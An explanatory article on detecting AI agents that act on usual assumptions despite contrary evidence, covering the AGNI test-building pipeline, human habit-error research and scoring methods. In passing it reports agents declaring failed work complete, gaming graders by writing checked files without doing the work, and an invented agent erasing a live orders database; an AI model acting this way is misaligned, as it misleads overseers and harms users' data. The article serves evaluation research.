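# Detecting when AI agents act on the typical situation instead of the actual one

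## What the failure is and how it differs from other errors

An AI agent is a language model that works on a computer without a person directing each step. It reads files, runs commands, and uses the results to choose its next action. Most of these actions rest on assumptions that are usually true, such as that a folder accepts new files, that a command works as its manual describes, or that a file named "test" has to do with testing. Sometimes an assumption is false in the case at hand, and the agent has or could get evidence of this, but it still does what would be right in the usual case.

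In an invented example, a developer asks an agent to empty the test database before a new round of tests. The agent opens a settings file called test.env to find the connection string, which gives a program the database's address and name. The address is "orders-live" because a colleague had pointed the test settings at the live database the week before to track down a bug, and had forgotten to change them back. The agent runs the delete command and erases the company's orders.

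The agent's default assumption was that the file led to a test database. A default assumption is something an agent takes to be true because it usually is, without having checked it in the current case. An agent counts as making one if its plan makes sense only when the assumption holds, regardless of what it believes internally. The deletion was a default error, which is an action that would have been right if the default assumption were true but is wrong in the actual case, even though evidence against the assumption was available.

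That last condition excludes cases where the agent had no way to tell that its situation was unusual. If the address had been "db-7" and nothing in the project had distinguished a live database from a test one, the same deletion would have been bad luck, or the fault of whoever edited the settings. What counts as "available" is a matter of judgement. It surely covers text the agent has already received and anything that one quick command would have shown, but a fact in a colleague's private messages falls outside it.

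A tool is anything the agent can call to look or act, such as a terminal for typed commands or a web browser. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, runs its actions and returns the results. A language model by itself only produces text, so in the example the model wrote the delete command and the harness ran it. The trajectory is the full record of one run: what the agent saw, reasoned and did, step by step. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a study of command-line agents, writes the trajectory as a sequence (o₀, r₁, a₁, o₁, r₂, a₂, o₂, …), where o₀ holds the instruction and the first view of the computer, and each turn adds some reasoning r, an action a and a new observation o. A default error can be located in this sequence, because either some observation contains the evidence and a later action goes against it, or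 no action ever fetched the evidence.

A grader, usually a small program, checks whether each run succeeded. Pass@1 is the share of single attempts that succeed, so an agent that solves a task in three of five independent runs has a pass@1 of 60% on that task.

An agent's default assumptions depend more on its plan than on its task. Singh and colleagues give the example of an agent that saves its work in a folder and assumes the folder is writable. Making the folder read-only breaks that plan. An agent that saved its work somewhere else would not notice the change, so its run would not show whether it could cope with it.

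### Four points at which a run can go wrong

When an agent's default assumption is false, the agent has several chances to catch the problem before it takes a wrong action, and it can miss any of them. Singh and colleagues label trajectories by the stage the agent reached in handling the problem, and these stages correspond to four points of failure.

| Where the run fails | What happens in the database example | Stage the run does not reach |
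|---|---|---|
| The evidence was never seen | The agent deletes through a ready-made script and never opens the settings file | Observed |
| Seen but not noticed | "orders-live" appears in the output, and nothing in the agent's reasoning takes it up | Recognized |
| Noticed but not explained | The agent remarks that the name is odd for a test database and goes on without finding out why | Diagnosed |
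| Explained but not acted on | The agent works out that the settings lead to the live database, and still runs the delete command from its old plan | Revised |

A general error message counts as observed evidence only if it points to the changed condition. Restating a symptom does not count as a diagnosis. A run counts as "revised" only if the agent uses a new method that gets past the obstacle. The fourth row therefore also includes runs in which the agent tried the wrong remedy, so it covers slightly more than its label describes.

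Two runs from the same study show how this failure differs from other errors. The agent had to build a login service and package it as a single file that the grader would start. The experimenters had added a setting that pointed the service to a missing database script, so the package built without errors but crashed on launch. One run of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 launched it, read the error and fixed the cause. Another run of the same model confirmed that the file existed, declared the work complete, and failed all ten tests. It had seen no sign of a problem because it never launched the package.

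Another task was to count the lines in log files that contained the words ERROR, WARNING and INFO. The experimenters had stored the logs in UTF-16, a text encoding that puts an extra zero byte between the letters, so an ordinary search found nothing. A GPT-5.5 run found the zero counts suspicious but didn't work out their cause. It repeated the same kind of search, got zeros again and reported them. A run of the smaller GPT-5.4-mini inspected the raw bytes, identified the encoding and counted 4, 3 and 8 lines.

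The fourth kind of failure is stranger. An agent running Kimi-2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had to recover lost edits to a website, including an updated biography. Git, the program that keeps a project's history, had automatically reapplied an old decision and kept the old biography. The agent read the text and recognized that it was the old version, but accepted Git's "resolved" status and saved it anyway.

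A case where the agent saw the evidence but did not notice it is the hardest of the four to establish, because the label depends on finding no sign that the agent noticed. Singh and colleagues credit an agent with recognition only when its visible reasoning or commands engage with the evidence, so an agent that noticed the odd name but wrote nothing about it would get the same label as one that did not notice it.

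The distinction affects how to repair the failure. An instruction to run more checks might have prevented the error with the login service, but it would probably have done little for the biography, which the agent had already checked.

### Errors that look similar

An agent can fail in an unusual situation because it lacks the necessary skill. For example, an agent that cannot decode UTF-16 will miscount the lines in a UTF-16 log even if someone clearly tells it the encoding. Tests distinguish this kind of failure from acting on the typical situation by running a task in three versions. The base task is the ordinary one. The altered task has the same goal and grader, but one default assumption is false. The disclosed version is the altered task with instructions that include the change but no advice on how to handle it.

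Suppose an agent passes 90% of base tasks, 60% of their altered versions and 80% of the disclosed ones (invented figures). Its adaptation gap, the success rate on base tasks minus the rate on altered tasks, is 30 percentage points. Disclosure recovers 20 of those points, so the recovery fraction is two thirds. Lack of skill could explain the remaining 10 points, but it is a poor explanation for the 20 recovered. However, Singh and colleagues point out that an agent that knows of the change from the start can plan around it and never has to abandon a plan halfway. Success on the disclosed version therefore shows that the agent could do the work, but not at which of the four possible failure points it went wrong before.

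This failure also differs from hallucination, in which a model invents facts, such as a backup nobody made. The agent in the database example instead assumed something that is true of most files called test.env. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) draws this distinction for mathematical problems and puzzles, and also separates the failure from prompt brittleness, in which small changes of wording make the answers unstable. One of its puzzles changes the problem in which breeding rabbits multiply in a Fibonacci sequence by making the rabbits "permanently infertile". A model reinterpreted this as temporarily infertile and solved the famous version. To rule out simple misunderstanding, Jang and colleagues also scored the models on only those attempts in which the early reasoning reflected the changed condition. Another language model judged this from the first 15 paragraphs,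 so the check shows that the condition was taken up in the written reasoning, not necessarily that the model understood it. Even so, the condition was stated in the question, and the failures in these attempts must have come after the model saw it.

An agent can also make the opposite error and abandon a sound default because it trusted a false tool result. Any fix that makes the agent believe whatever it observes replaces one error with the other.

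An agent may also know the facts and go ahead anyway. Research on human error calls this a violation. *The interrelatedness of error prevention and error management* reserves the word for deliberate departures and treats errors as unintended. If the agent had reasoned "this is the live database, but deleting it is the fastest way to finish", the deletion would be a violation, which is much more worrying than an error. Violations can be hard to distinguish from cases that are "explained but not acted on". In the biography run, the agent appears to have lost track of what it had worked out, since it declared the changes restored. When a trajectory contains the discovery and then the action, with no reasoning in between, the right label is "undecided".

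### When acting on the default is reasonable

Agents still need default assumptions, because an agent that verified every one would never finish a task. Whether it should act or check depends on how likely an exception is and how much harm a mistake would do. An unlikely exception can still lead to a serious mistake. The numbers that follow are illustrative.

Suppose 2% of the databases an agent reaches through a file called test.env are live, and the agent now reads the address "orders-live". The name is strong evidence that the database is live, but not proof, since people copy settings and give test databases misleading names. Suppose a live database is 20 times more likely than a test database to have such a name. The odds of "live" against "test" then rise from 2 to 98 to 40 to 98, which is a probability of 40/138, or about 29%. An agent that had to choose one answer should still choose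 "test", because it is more than twice as likely.

The agent's belief was reasonable, but it was wrong to delete without checking. Suppose a pause to check carries a loss of 1, a wrong deletion carries a loss of 100, and the check settles the question. If the probability of "live" is p, the expected loss is 100 × p for deleting at once and 1 for pausing, so pausing is better whenever p is above 1%. At 29%, the agent that deletes accepts an expected loss of 29 to avoid a loss of 1.

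With these stakes, the starting figure of 2% was already above the threshold, so the agent should have checked even before it read the odd address. The address made the case for checking overwhelming. If only one such file in 5,000 led to a live database, the same evidence would raise the probability to about 0.4%, and going ahead would be defensible.

The threshold is the harm done by pausing to check divided by the harm done by the wrong action, so it depends on the action. Suppose the task had been to read a table, and reading from the wrong database was only three times as harmful as pausing. The agent should then check only if the chance of having the wrong database is above 33%, so at 29% it should carry on. It will sometimes read from the live database as a result. That still counts as a default error, because the evidence was there. But even a sensible agent will make a few such errors,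 so a single minor one is weak evidence that an agent is careless.

### Habit errors in people

Psychologists described this pattern in people long before AI agents existed. In experiments that Abraham Luchins published in 1942, people had to work out how to measure an amount of water with three jars of fixed size. *Mind the Trap*, a later study of mental rigidity, includes a problem of this type in which the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the goal is 100. The solution is to fill the second jar, then pour off enough to fill the first jar once and the third jar twice (127 − 21 − 3 − 3).

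Shulman (1951), in *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving*, describes the order of Luchins's eleven problems. The first six required this long recipe. The next two, called "critical" problems, could also be solved with a shorter one. In one of them, the jars held 23, 49 and 3 and the goal was 20, which is 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 or simply 23 − 3. The long recipe failed on the ninth problem, where the jars held 14, 39 and 8 and the goal was 6. It gives 9, while 14 − 8 gives the answer. The last two were also critical problems. In one group of college freshmen, 77% of the solutions to the first two critical problems followed the long recipe.

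Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, repeated the experiment with 81 students and varied the amount of practice. Of the students who had no practice, 76% used the short recipe on both of the early critical problems, compared with 27% after five practice problems and none after ten. Luchins had thought that practice beyond the first problem made no difference. These results suggest he was wrong, though the six groups were small.

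The critical problems only loosely match a default error, because the long recipe still gives a correct answer there. The problem on which the recipe fails is a closer match, and people did much better on it. All the students who had done five or ten practice problems solved it, as did 75% of those who had done 20 and 43% of those who had done 40. People seem to drop a habit more easily when it visibly fails than when it still works, which is some reason to worry about defaults that fail without any visible sign, such as a mistaken deletion that runs without an error message.

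People, like AI agents, can see evidence without noticing it. *Using position rather than color at the traffic light*, a study of how people drift from their instructions, describes recent eye-tracking work on the water-jar task. This work suggests that people who never find the shorter method keep their attention on the parts of the old one, even though the numbers they need are in plain view throughout.

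James Reason, a British psychologist, extended the study of these errors from puzzles to accidents. The British Academy's memoir *James Reason* recalls one of his harmless examples, trying to open a friend's door with one's own key. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of his book The Human Contribution, Reason describes train drivers who perceive a red signal as green because they have always met a green one at that spot, and he links such errors to the deadly Harrow rail disaster of 1952. He writes that people doing familiar tasks sometimes accept a crude match to what they expect. Such errors are called "strong but wrong", which the Josie King Foundation's *Types of Errors* explains as behaviour that fits past practice but not present circumstances.

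Reason distinguishes slips and lapses, in which the action does not go as planned, from mistakes, in which the action goes as planned but the plan is inadequate. One kind of mistake is misapplying a normally good rule. The invented deletion is a mistake of this kind, since the agent did exactly what it had planned. Reason also insists that errors are not random, because the same situations keep producing the same errors in different people. This regularity makes it possible to design a test for them.

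Freed and Remington used the term "default assumption" in *A conceptual framework for predicting error in complex human-machine environments*, which describes a computer model of an air traffic controller they built at NASA's Ames Research Center. The simulated controller hears that the left of two runways is closed. For ten minutes it checks its memory before assigning a plane to a runway. After that it assumes both are open unless something reminds it of the closure. In busy traffic the radar provides a reminder, because it shows one line of approaching planes instead of the usual two. In quiet traffic no lines form, so the controller may send a heavy plane to the closed runway. Freed and Remington treat relying on the default as a trade-off, like the one calculated above, between the risk of an error and the effort of searching memory for a fact that usually just confirms the default.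 The scenario is hypothetical and simulated, but it suggests looking for errors where the usual cue that something is different is missing.

It is unclear how similar people and language models are in this respect. In *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?*, Haq, Chhaya and colleagues (2025) tested three older models with a design similar to Luchins's, using six arithmetic problems that needed several steps and six that allowed a shortcut. Seeing the long problems first mostly raised the models' accuracy on the short ones and did not change the number of steps in their solutions. Haq and colleagues still see signs of a mental set, because the models took more steps when asked to reason step by step. But that differs from the effect Luchins found, and six problems of each type are too few to support a firm conclusion either way.

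Luchins's subjects formed their habit over a few problems, whereas an agent acquires most of its habits in training. Singh and colleagues call these learned priors about how such environments typically behave. A tester therefore doesn't need to instill a habit first and can start from an assumption the agent already makes.

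## How to build a test that breaks one assumption

A test for default errors needs two versions of one task that differ in a single respect, and that respect has to matter to the way agents really do the task. Singh and colleagues produced several hundred such pairs with AGNI (short for Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), a pipeline in which a language model looks for assumptions in successful runs and then edits the computer so that one of them is false. A person can follow the same procedure by hand:

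1. Collect successful runs on a base task.
2. List what those runs relied on that the instructions never promised.
3. Choose one of these assumptions.
4. Make it false, and leave the goal, the instructions and the grader as they are.
5. Show that the altered task is fair.
6. Write the disclosed version.

In one of AGNI's tasks, for example, the agent has to start a server for MLflow, a program that tracks machine-learning models. The agent then has to train a small model on random data and register it with the server under the name "gpt-5".

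### From successful runs to one false assumption

Most command-line tasks can be done in many ways, so a tester who has only the instructions must guess how agents will approach the task. AGNI therefore begins by having GPT-5.5, a capable model that also fills every other role in the pipeline, attempt the task eight times. If all eight attempts fail, AGNI drops the task, because a success rate of zero cannot fall when the task gets harder.

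In the second step, the model reads the instructions, the files, the grader, a reference solution and all eight trajectories, including the failed ones. It then lists the assumptions behind the trajectories and records which runs relied on each one, the evidence for that, and what an agent would have to notice if the assumption were false. In the MLflow task, the runs started the server with nohup, a standard command that keeps a program running after the terminal closes. The instructions required a server running in the background but did not guarantee that nohup would work.

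Singh and colleagues sort assumptions into four kinds but do not say which kind each of their examples is, so the last column of this table is an interpretation.

| Kind of assumption | What the agent takes for granted | A change that makes it false |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent observes | Which files and data exist, where they are and what they look like | A table of software releases repeats its header line before the third release |
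| What its tools can do | Which commands are available and how to call them | nohup refuses to start the server |
| What is permitted | Permissions, resource limits, writable folders | The folder for the results is read-only |
| How the environment responds | What commands and programs do when they run | A hidden setting makes the archive program put "raw/" in front of every filename |

The list mainly helps with the search. Someone who thinks only of missing files will overlook a program that still runs but now behaves slightly differently. AGNI proposes five changes for each kind that applies to the task, then takes candidates from each kind in turn so that no single kind crowds out the rest.

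A good candidate for the third step is an assumption that successful runs relied on but the grader does not require. If the grader checks for a report at a fixed path, that path is part of the task, and moving it would change the goal. The agent should also need more than a quick look to deal with the change. AGNI's instructions to the model classify moving a file as a weak change if one look at the folder reveals its new location. Stronger changes include a permission barrier halfway through the task or a tool whose behavior has changed without notice.

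If a test breaks several assumptions at once, nobody can tell which change caused a failure. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) describes a grid game in which the agent has to collect three keys and leave through a door. Meanwhile, its view is noisy, hazards spread, the game occasionally moves it to another square, and its actions become less reliable. To separate these effects, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also ran games with only one disturbance switched on. Some disturbances appeared to help. GPT-5.2 won nearly every game in which it was moved every ten steps, perhaps because it saw more of the map that way. Each setting had only five games, so this could be luck. Still, testers shouldn't assume that a change meant to make a task harder will do so.

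AGNI does not always isolate one change either. In the task about recovering lost website edits, where Git reapplied an old decision, the altered version also has a rebuilt project history, with simpler early versions and a named shortcut to the lost edits. These changes probably make the edits slightly easier to find, so a comparison with the base task reflects both the added difficulty and this help.

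For the fourth step in the MLflow task, AGNI added a script named nohup to a folder that the system searches first. An agent that tries to launch the server with nohup gets the message "Operation not permitted". The real nohup is still in its usual folder, and the server also starts without nohup. AGNI may adjust the grader if, say, a path has moved, but it may not change what the grader checks. It also may not leave hints about the change to the environment in the instructions, comments or help files.

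### Showing that the altered task is fair

A failure on the altered task is informative only if a competent agent could have succeeded and success required dealing with the change. AGNI accepts tasks that pass five checks.

| Check | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| A solution adapted to the change passes the grader | The change has made the task impossible |
| The original solution fails | The change does not affect the usual strategy |
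| At least one of eight fresh runs passes | Only someone who already knows about the change can solve the task |
| Every successful run really adapts to the change | Agents can succeed without noticing anything |
| No run games the grader | Agents can fake success |

The grader decides the first three checks mechanically. If the new environment does not start or the adapted solution fails, the model gets one chance to repair its work before AGNI discards the candidate. The last two checks depend on a language model's reading of the trajectories, which can be wrong.

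The second check shows that one known solution breaks, but another agent might never use the part that changed. Singh and colleagues therefore tested whether changes derived from GPT-5.5's habits also affected six other models. Depending on the model and the set of tasks, between 90.7% and 99.0% of runs on altered tasks used the changed component. At most 2.7% of the successful runs avoided it. Someone who builds a test by hand should also count how many runs use the changed component, because runs that avoid it don't test the assumption.

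The third check is a coarse filter because an altered task passes if GPT-5.5 solves it in at least one of eight runs. A task that the model has a 20% chance of solving passes 83% of the time (1 − 0.8⁸), and one that it has a 5% chance of solving passes 34% of the time (1 − 0.95⁸). The check therefore mostly removes tasks that this model almost never solves, and some of those may have been fair.

The check for gaming matters more here than in an ordinary benchmark, because an agent whose usual route is blocked has a reason to look for a shortcut, such as writing the file the grader checks for without doing the work that should produce it. *TestJack* (2026), a study of coding benchmarks, points out that a fixed set of tests can cover only what its writers foresaw, so an agent may pass every test without finishing the job. AGNI rejects a task if an agent tries to game the grader in any of the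 eight runs, even if the attempt fails.

A wrong action counts as a default error only if evidence against the assumption was available, a condition that AGNI's list leaves out or at most implies. A successful run suggests that such evidence was available but doesn't show where. *When Agents Overtrust Environmental Evidence* (Sheng, Wang and Zhou, 2026) is more explicit about this condition. Its benchmark gives agents stale or false claims, such as a note that the correct address for uploading a report is out of date. It includes a case only if a program can recognise the correct path, the false path and an opportunity to verify the claim. For every altered task, it helps to write down which observation would reveal the change and how the agent could get it.

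Two runs of GPT-5.4-mini show what the finished MLflow task measures. The agent got the error message in both. In one run, it read the launch log, identified nohup as the obstacle and started the server directly. After confirming that the server responded, it trained and registered the model and passed all three tests. In the other run, it kept trying launch commands that used nohup, never got a working server and failed all three tests. Both runs used the same model and the working command was simple, so lack of skill probably doesn't explain the failure.

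### An example without an error message

The previous section's task of counting ERROR, WARNING and INFO lines in log files went through the same steps but tests something different. The original solution searched the files for the three words, which relied on the logs being in UTF-8, an encoding that uses one byte for each English letter. The instructions specified where the logs were and what to count, but not how the text was encoded.

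AGNI saved the same records under the same filenames in UTF-16, whose extra zero bytes keep an ordinary search from finding the words. The original solution therefore reported three counts of zero and failed, while a solution that decoded the files first gave the right counts.

This change is harder to catch than the blocked command because zero is a possible answer. A quiet system may log no errors for a day. But it is odd for log files full of text to contain none of the three usual labels, and a look at the raw bytes shows whether the encoding is the reason. The GPT-5.5 run that accepted the zeros had repeated its search first, but the repeat relied on the same assumption about the encoding, so it could not confirm the result. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini got the counts right, but a single run of each model is little evidence of which is better in general.

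### The disclosed version and the comprehension check

In the sixth step, AGNI adds a note of two to six sentences to the instructions. The note identifies the unusual component and describes how it behaves. It may not recommend a remedy, a different tool or a flag, and it may not mention tests or scoring. An invented example for the log files is "The files in the log folder are encoded in UTF-16, not UTF-8." Adding "so decode them before searching" would break the rule against recommending a remedy.

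Disclosing a fact gives away more of the solution in some tasks than in others. An agent that knows about text encodings hardly needs to be told what to do once it has read the word UTF-16, but an agent told that nohup won't launch the server still has to find another way to launch it. If disclosure helps more on one task than on another, this difference may be part of the reason.

An agent can also fail the disclosed version because it did not understand the note. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, devised a control for this. They gave language models familiar tasks with altered rules and stated those rules in the prompt. One task was addition in base 9, where the number after 8 is written 10. In base 9, 35 + 26 is 62, and a model that answers 61 has added in base 10. But the wrong answer alone does not show whether the model understood the rule and reverted to base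 10 out of habit or never understood it.

Wu and colleagues therefore added a comprehension check, a much easier question about the same rule. For base 9, they asked for the next whole number after a given one. The question must have different answers under the usual and altered rules. A tester can ask what comes after 8, which is 9 in base 10 and 10 in base 9, but not what comes after 3, which is 4 in both.

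Wu and colleagues used different checks for other tasks. For chess with the knights and bishops swapped, they asked the model where those pieces start. For drawing an object upside down, they told the model to add a straight line at the top of the canvas and looked at whether it flipped the line too.

If a model passes the check and still does much worse under the altered rule, misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the gap. If it fails the check, the gap could come from misunderstanding or from reliance on the usual rule. Wu and colleagues argue that some gaps were large enough to suggest reliance on the usual rule anyway, as when accuracy in addition fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. That is plausible, but testers don't need to infer this from the size of the gap if they choose changes that agents have been shown to understand.

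The check relies on intuition about which question counts as easier. For most tasks, Wu and colleagues put the check question in a separate prompt, so a pass shows that the model can understand the rule, but not that it kept track of the rule during the failed attempt. In a test with a hidden change, a question such as "Which encoding do these logs use?" would reveal the change, so it belongs in the disclosed version or after the run has ended.

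One task can also be harder than another even when the agent understands both. Sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average, and base 11 needs an extra digit symbol. AGNI's altered tasks also often require an extra step, such as decoding a file. The disclosed version controls for this because it requires the same step.

### Which kind of change to make

Plausible changes make the results more relevant to real work. Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 rate all 345 changes in their final test sets from 1 to 5 for how plausibly the condition could arise in practice. It gave 72% of them a 4 or a 5, and none a 1. The model rated the changes without seeing the solutions or the grader, but it had proposed them itself, so people who run such systems would be better judges.

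A separate rating measured how faithfully each change imitated the real condition. Its guidelines count a script that singles out one exact command as a crude or simplified imitation, and the replacement for nohup comes close to that. A real machine might well restrict background programs, but rarely through a fake nohup that rejects one server.

Bizarre changes are easier to state exactly than plausible ones, and an agent is less likely to have learned how to handle them. One example is the programming language Wu and colleagues invented, which is identical to Python except that it numbers list items from one. An agent that copes with a common, plausible exception may simply have learned a second habit. All the models in Wu and colleagues' study, for instance, added better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11. Plausible changes are still the better choice for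 deciding whether to use an agent at work, provided that some of them are rare. A bizarre change may also reveal to the agent that it is in a test.

Whether to tell the agent about the change depends on the purpose of the test. If the instructions state the change, the test shows whether the agent can act on an unusual fact. Supervisors usually also want to know whether the agent would discover that fact itself, which requires leaving it out of the instructions.

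A general warning in the prompt can change the result a great deal. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested agents on ToolMaze, a set of 400 tasks in which tools return errors or wrong data, with and without a hint that tools may fail. When the first call to a tool silently returned wrong data, the hint raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate from 6.75% to 43.25%. On tasks without faults, its success rate fell slightly, from 71.25% to 68.75%. The prompt in Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's grid game also includes a warning that the world may change over time, which may have affected their results. Agents in real use seldom get such a warning, so the main test should leave it out.

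Changes that raise an error and changes that fail silently test different abilities. After an error message, the agent has to find out what is wrong, but after a silent failure it first has to notice that there is a problem. Zhu and colleagues report that the recovery rate was around 37% lower for silent faults. A test that only includes changes that raise errors would therefore make agents look more adaptable than they are.

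Silent changes need more care because a tester can easily hide all evidence of them. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) describes a test in which a server returns a wrong number with a success code. The server returns the same wrong number on every call, so asking again does not help. The product catalogue returns only a count, so the agent cannot check the number against the records. A tester who uses this design needs to leave another way to find the fault, such as separate counts of open and closed orders that add up to more than the total.

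Zhu and colleagues used both faults that affected only the first call and faults that persisted. Retrying is the right response only to the first kind, so a test for agents that keep using a failed method should use a permanent fault.

AGNI makes its changes before the run starts, which is simple and gives every run the same conditions. A change during the run is closer to Luchins's water jar experiments, because the agent first learns that a method works and then has to give it up. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) gave agents three groups of tools that did the same job. Only one group was reliable at a time, and the tools' names and descriptions didn't show which. After a shared start of 40 turns, each run split into three branches. In one, a group that had been reliable earlier became reliable again. In another, a group that had never been reliable became reliable,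 and in the third, nothing changed.

The third branch, where nothing changes, is essential. GPT-5.5 sent 52% of its calls to the reliable tools after the shift back to the earlier group, but the share was also 52% when nothing had changed, because the model tended to call several groups at once. Without that comparison, a tester would have mistaken this habit for partial adaptation to the change. Changes during a run therefore take more work to set up and more runs to interpret, but they are worth testing for agents that will work in long sessions on systems that other people are modifying.

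The last choice is who writes the changes. Wu and colleagues designed theirs by hand, so each case shows clearly which rule differs and why the new answer is right, but this requires guessing what agents rely on. Zhu and colleagues also used prepared faults, but partly solved this problem by attaching the fault to whichever of several equivalent tools the agent called first. Every agent therefore got the same false response, whichever tool it preferred.

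Machine-generated changes can follow the agent's actual strategy and are available in large numbers. AGNI produced 4,000 training pairs besides its test pairs. Singh and colleagues concede that using language models to build and judge the tasks may introduce biases that their checks do not remove. For a test of a few dozen tasks, it makes sense to let a model propose the changes and have a person read every one that passes the checks, along with at least one successful and one failed run.

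### Why the gap is not a failure rate for ordinary work

AGNI keeps only changes that break the original solution. A test of adaptation has to do this, but as a result the adaptation gap does not measure how often the agent will fail on ordinary tasks.

Suppose an agent solves 90% of base tasks and 60% of the altered ones, and one in 200 of its ordinary tasks contains a similar change (all figures are invented). Such changes then lower its overall success rate by 30/200, or 0.15 percentage points. If one task in ten contained such a change, the loss would be 3 points. The test measures the 30-point drop, but you need records of real work to determine how often such changes occur and how much harm each failure would do.

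The same caution applies to other benchmarks, such as the tests by Sheng and colleagues, in which agents followed the false path in 83% of 3,850 runs. The framework generated cases in five rounds, using each round's results to guide the next, which may have favoured cases that agents find hard. Sheng and colleagues say that their rates do not estimate how often deployed systems fail.

The average gap in AGNI also depends partly on how Singh and colleagues sampled the final pairs. They sorted the accepted pairs by how much the change lowered two smaller models' success, then drew from the groups with low, medium and high drops. A different mix of the three groups would have produced a different average gap for the same agent.

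Selection can also make the test too easy. The third acceptance check removes a change if GPT-5.5 failed all eight runs with it, but real systems contain some changes like that. Each altered task is also meant to contain only one change, whereas a neglected server may have several. An agent with a small gap on AGNI's tasks may therefore not cope with such a server.

GPT-5.5 was also one of the seven models that Singh and colleagues tested. It was at a disadvantage because the changes target assumptions from its own runs. But it had also solved every altered task at least once before the test began, which no other model was required to do. It is unclear which effect is larger, so comparing GPT-5.5 with the other six models is harder than comparing those six with one another. Such a set is fairest for comparing agents that had no part in building it, or one agent before and after a change to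 its instructions or harness, using the same pairs each time.

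## How to score the runs

A lower success rate on altered tasks does not by itself show that an agent made default errors. The altered tasks may need an extra step that the agent handles badly, or the agent may have noticed the change and run out of time. An unchanged success rate can also mislead. *ReverseMath* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reversed mathematical problems so that the old answer became a given and one of the old numbers became the unknown. On one set of competition-style problems, Qwen2.5-7B got 59.0% right in both versions. But several models with stable averages, including Qwen models, solved different problems before and after the reversal, so their gains offset their losses. A tester therefore needs to know which task pairs had different outcomes, what the failed runs produced and how they got there.

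### What the three success rates separate

Singh and colleagues calculate three measures from an agent's pass@1 on the base, altered and disclosed versions:

- adaptation gap = P(base) − P(altered)
- disclosure gain = P(disclosed) − P(altered)
- recovery fraction = disclosure gain ÷ adaptation gap

The gap is the total loss caused by the change. The gain is the part of that loss the agent recovers when it doesn't have to discover the change itself. The rest, P(base) − P(disclosed), is what the agent loses even when it knows about the change from the start.

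The gap also depends on how good the agent was to begin with. On 87 pairs built from Terminal-Bench 2, a public set of command-line tasks, GPT-5.4-mini's success rate fell from 75.9% to 46.6%, and the weaker GPT-OSS-120B's fell from 28.0% to 13.3%. GPT-OSS-120B's gap is half as large (14.7 points against 29.3), but its success rate fell by a larger proportion (53% against 39%). Reports should therefore give the success rates along with the gap.

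The recovery fraction only makes sense if the gap is clearly above zero. With a gap of 2 points and a gain of 3, the fraction is 150%, and one more failed run could change it a lot. For small gaps it is better to report the gain in points.

### The default-answer test

When an agent acts on a default assumption, its wrong answer should be the one that would have been right in the base task. For the base-9 sum 35 + 26, that answer is 61, the sum in base 10, so a different wrong answer such as 57 does not fit the pattern.

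O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues (2025), in *MatheMagic*, scored language models this way. They changed the rules of arithmetic in nine ways, for example by giving the plus sign the meaning of multiplication, and sorted the answers into four groups:

- correct answers
- reversion errors, which would be right in ordinary arithmetic
- novel errors, which are wrong under both sets of rules
- format errors, which a program could not read

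With more examples of a new rule, Qwen2.5 72B made fewer reversion errors on most tasks and more novel errors. It had gone from ignoring the rule to applying it badly. A success rate would not show this change, because it counts both kinds of error as the same failure.

Sometimes the usual answer is right by coincidence. For example, 2 + 2 and 2 × 2 are both 4. This was true of about 20% of the questions, and most models scored about 20% when given neither examples nor an explanation of the rule. On the other questions, no model scored above 0.4%. O'Brien and colleagues kept the coincidental questions partly to avoid teaching models that the usual answer is always wrong. But a tester looking for default errors should count them separately, because a correct answer to one doesn't show which rule the model used.

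A control experiment replaced the operators with arbitrary letters, as in "5 A 4". With eight examples, Qwen2.5 72B got 96.4% of these questions right, compared with about 29% when familiar operators had swapped meanings. The model could easily learn new meanings for symbols, so its difficulty with the swapped operators was probably in giving up their familiar meanings.

*Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021) used an early version of the test, replacing the answer in a text with a substitute and asking the same question again. Its memorization ratio is the number of original answers divided by the total number of original and substitute answers. It scored only questions that the model had answered correctly before the change. This restriction matters because, as *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out, the ratio is uninformative where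 the model may never have known the original answer. The ratio also ignores all other answers, so a model that gives two original answers, no substitutes and 98 unrelated answers gets 100%. It is safer to report default answers (here, the original ones) as a share of all wrong answers.

*CounterCount* (2026) does this for models that count the parts of objects in pictures. Average accuracy fell from 91.6% on ordinary images to 49.5% on altered ones, and in 77% of the errors on altered images, the models gave the usual count. Random miscounting should have spread the errors over many numbers, so this result rules it out. But a model that cannot make out the details might also give the usual number as its best guess.

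A perfect score on ordinary images shows that a model recognized the objects, but not that it can count their parts, because it could have given the usual number from memory. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), five models identified and counted correctly in every unaltered image but averaged about 17% on altered ones, where about 76% of their answers matched the expected default.

The test can also give evidence against a default error. When Zhao and colleagues reversed a set of problems that mix arithmetic and common sense, Nemotron-32B's score fell from 71.3% to 43.8%. But across all 20 models, only 0.2% of the answers to the reversed problems repeated the original answer, far too few to explain the drop. The highest share on any set was 5.7%. Some of the repeats may also be copying, since the reversed problem states the original answer as a given.

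The test needs a small change for computer tasks, because the correct result is often the same in both versions. For example, the log files contain 4, 3 and 8 matching lines in either encoding. The tester should instead look for the output that the usual method produces in the altered environment. AGNI already runs the original solution there to confirm that it fails, so the tester only has to save its output. For the logs, that output is three zeros. For the task with the repeated header line, it is four release files instead of three, and the extra one is named "release-version.json". One GPT-OSS-120B run produced that extra file and reported the task as complete.

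Some failures leave no such trace. A blocked nohup command results in no running server, but so do many other faults. Yes-or-no questions don't help either, because the only wrong answer to an altered question is the default one. A matching output also doesn't show whether the agent overlooked the evidence or noticed it but failed to work out the cause, so the scorer has to read the trajectory to find out.

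### Labelling the steps of a run

Singh and colleagues mark the step at which a run reaches each stage of handling the change. The examples in the last column are from the log-counting task.

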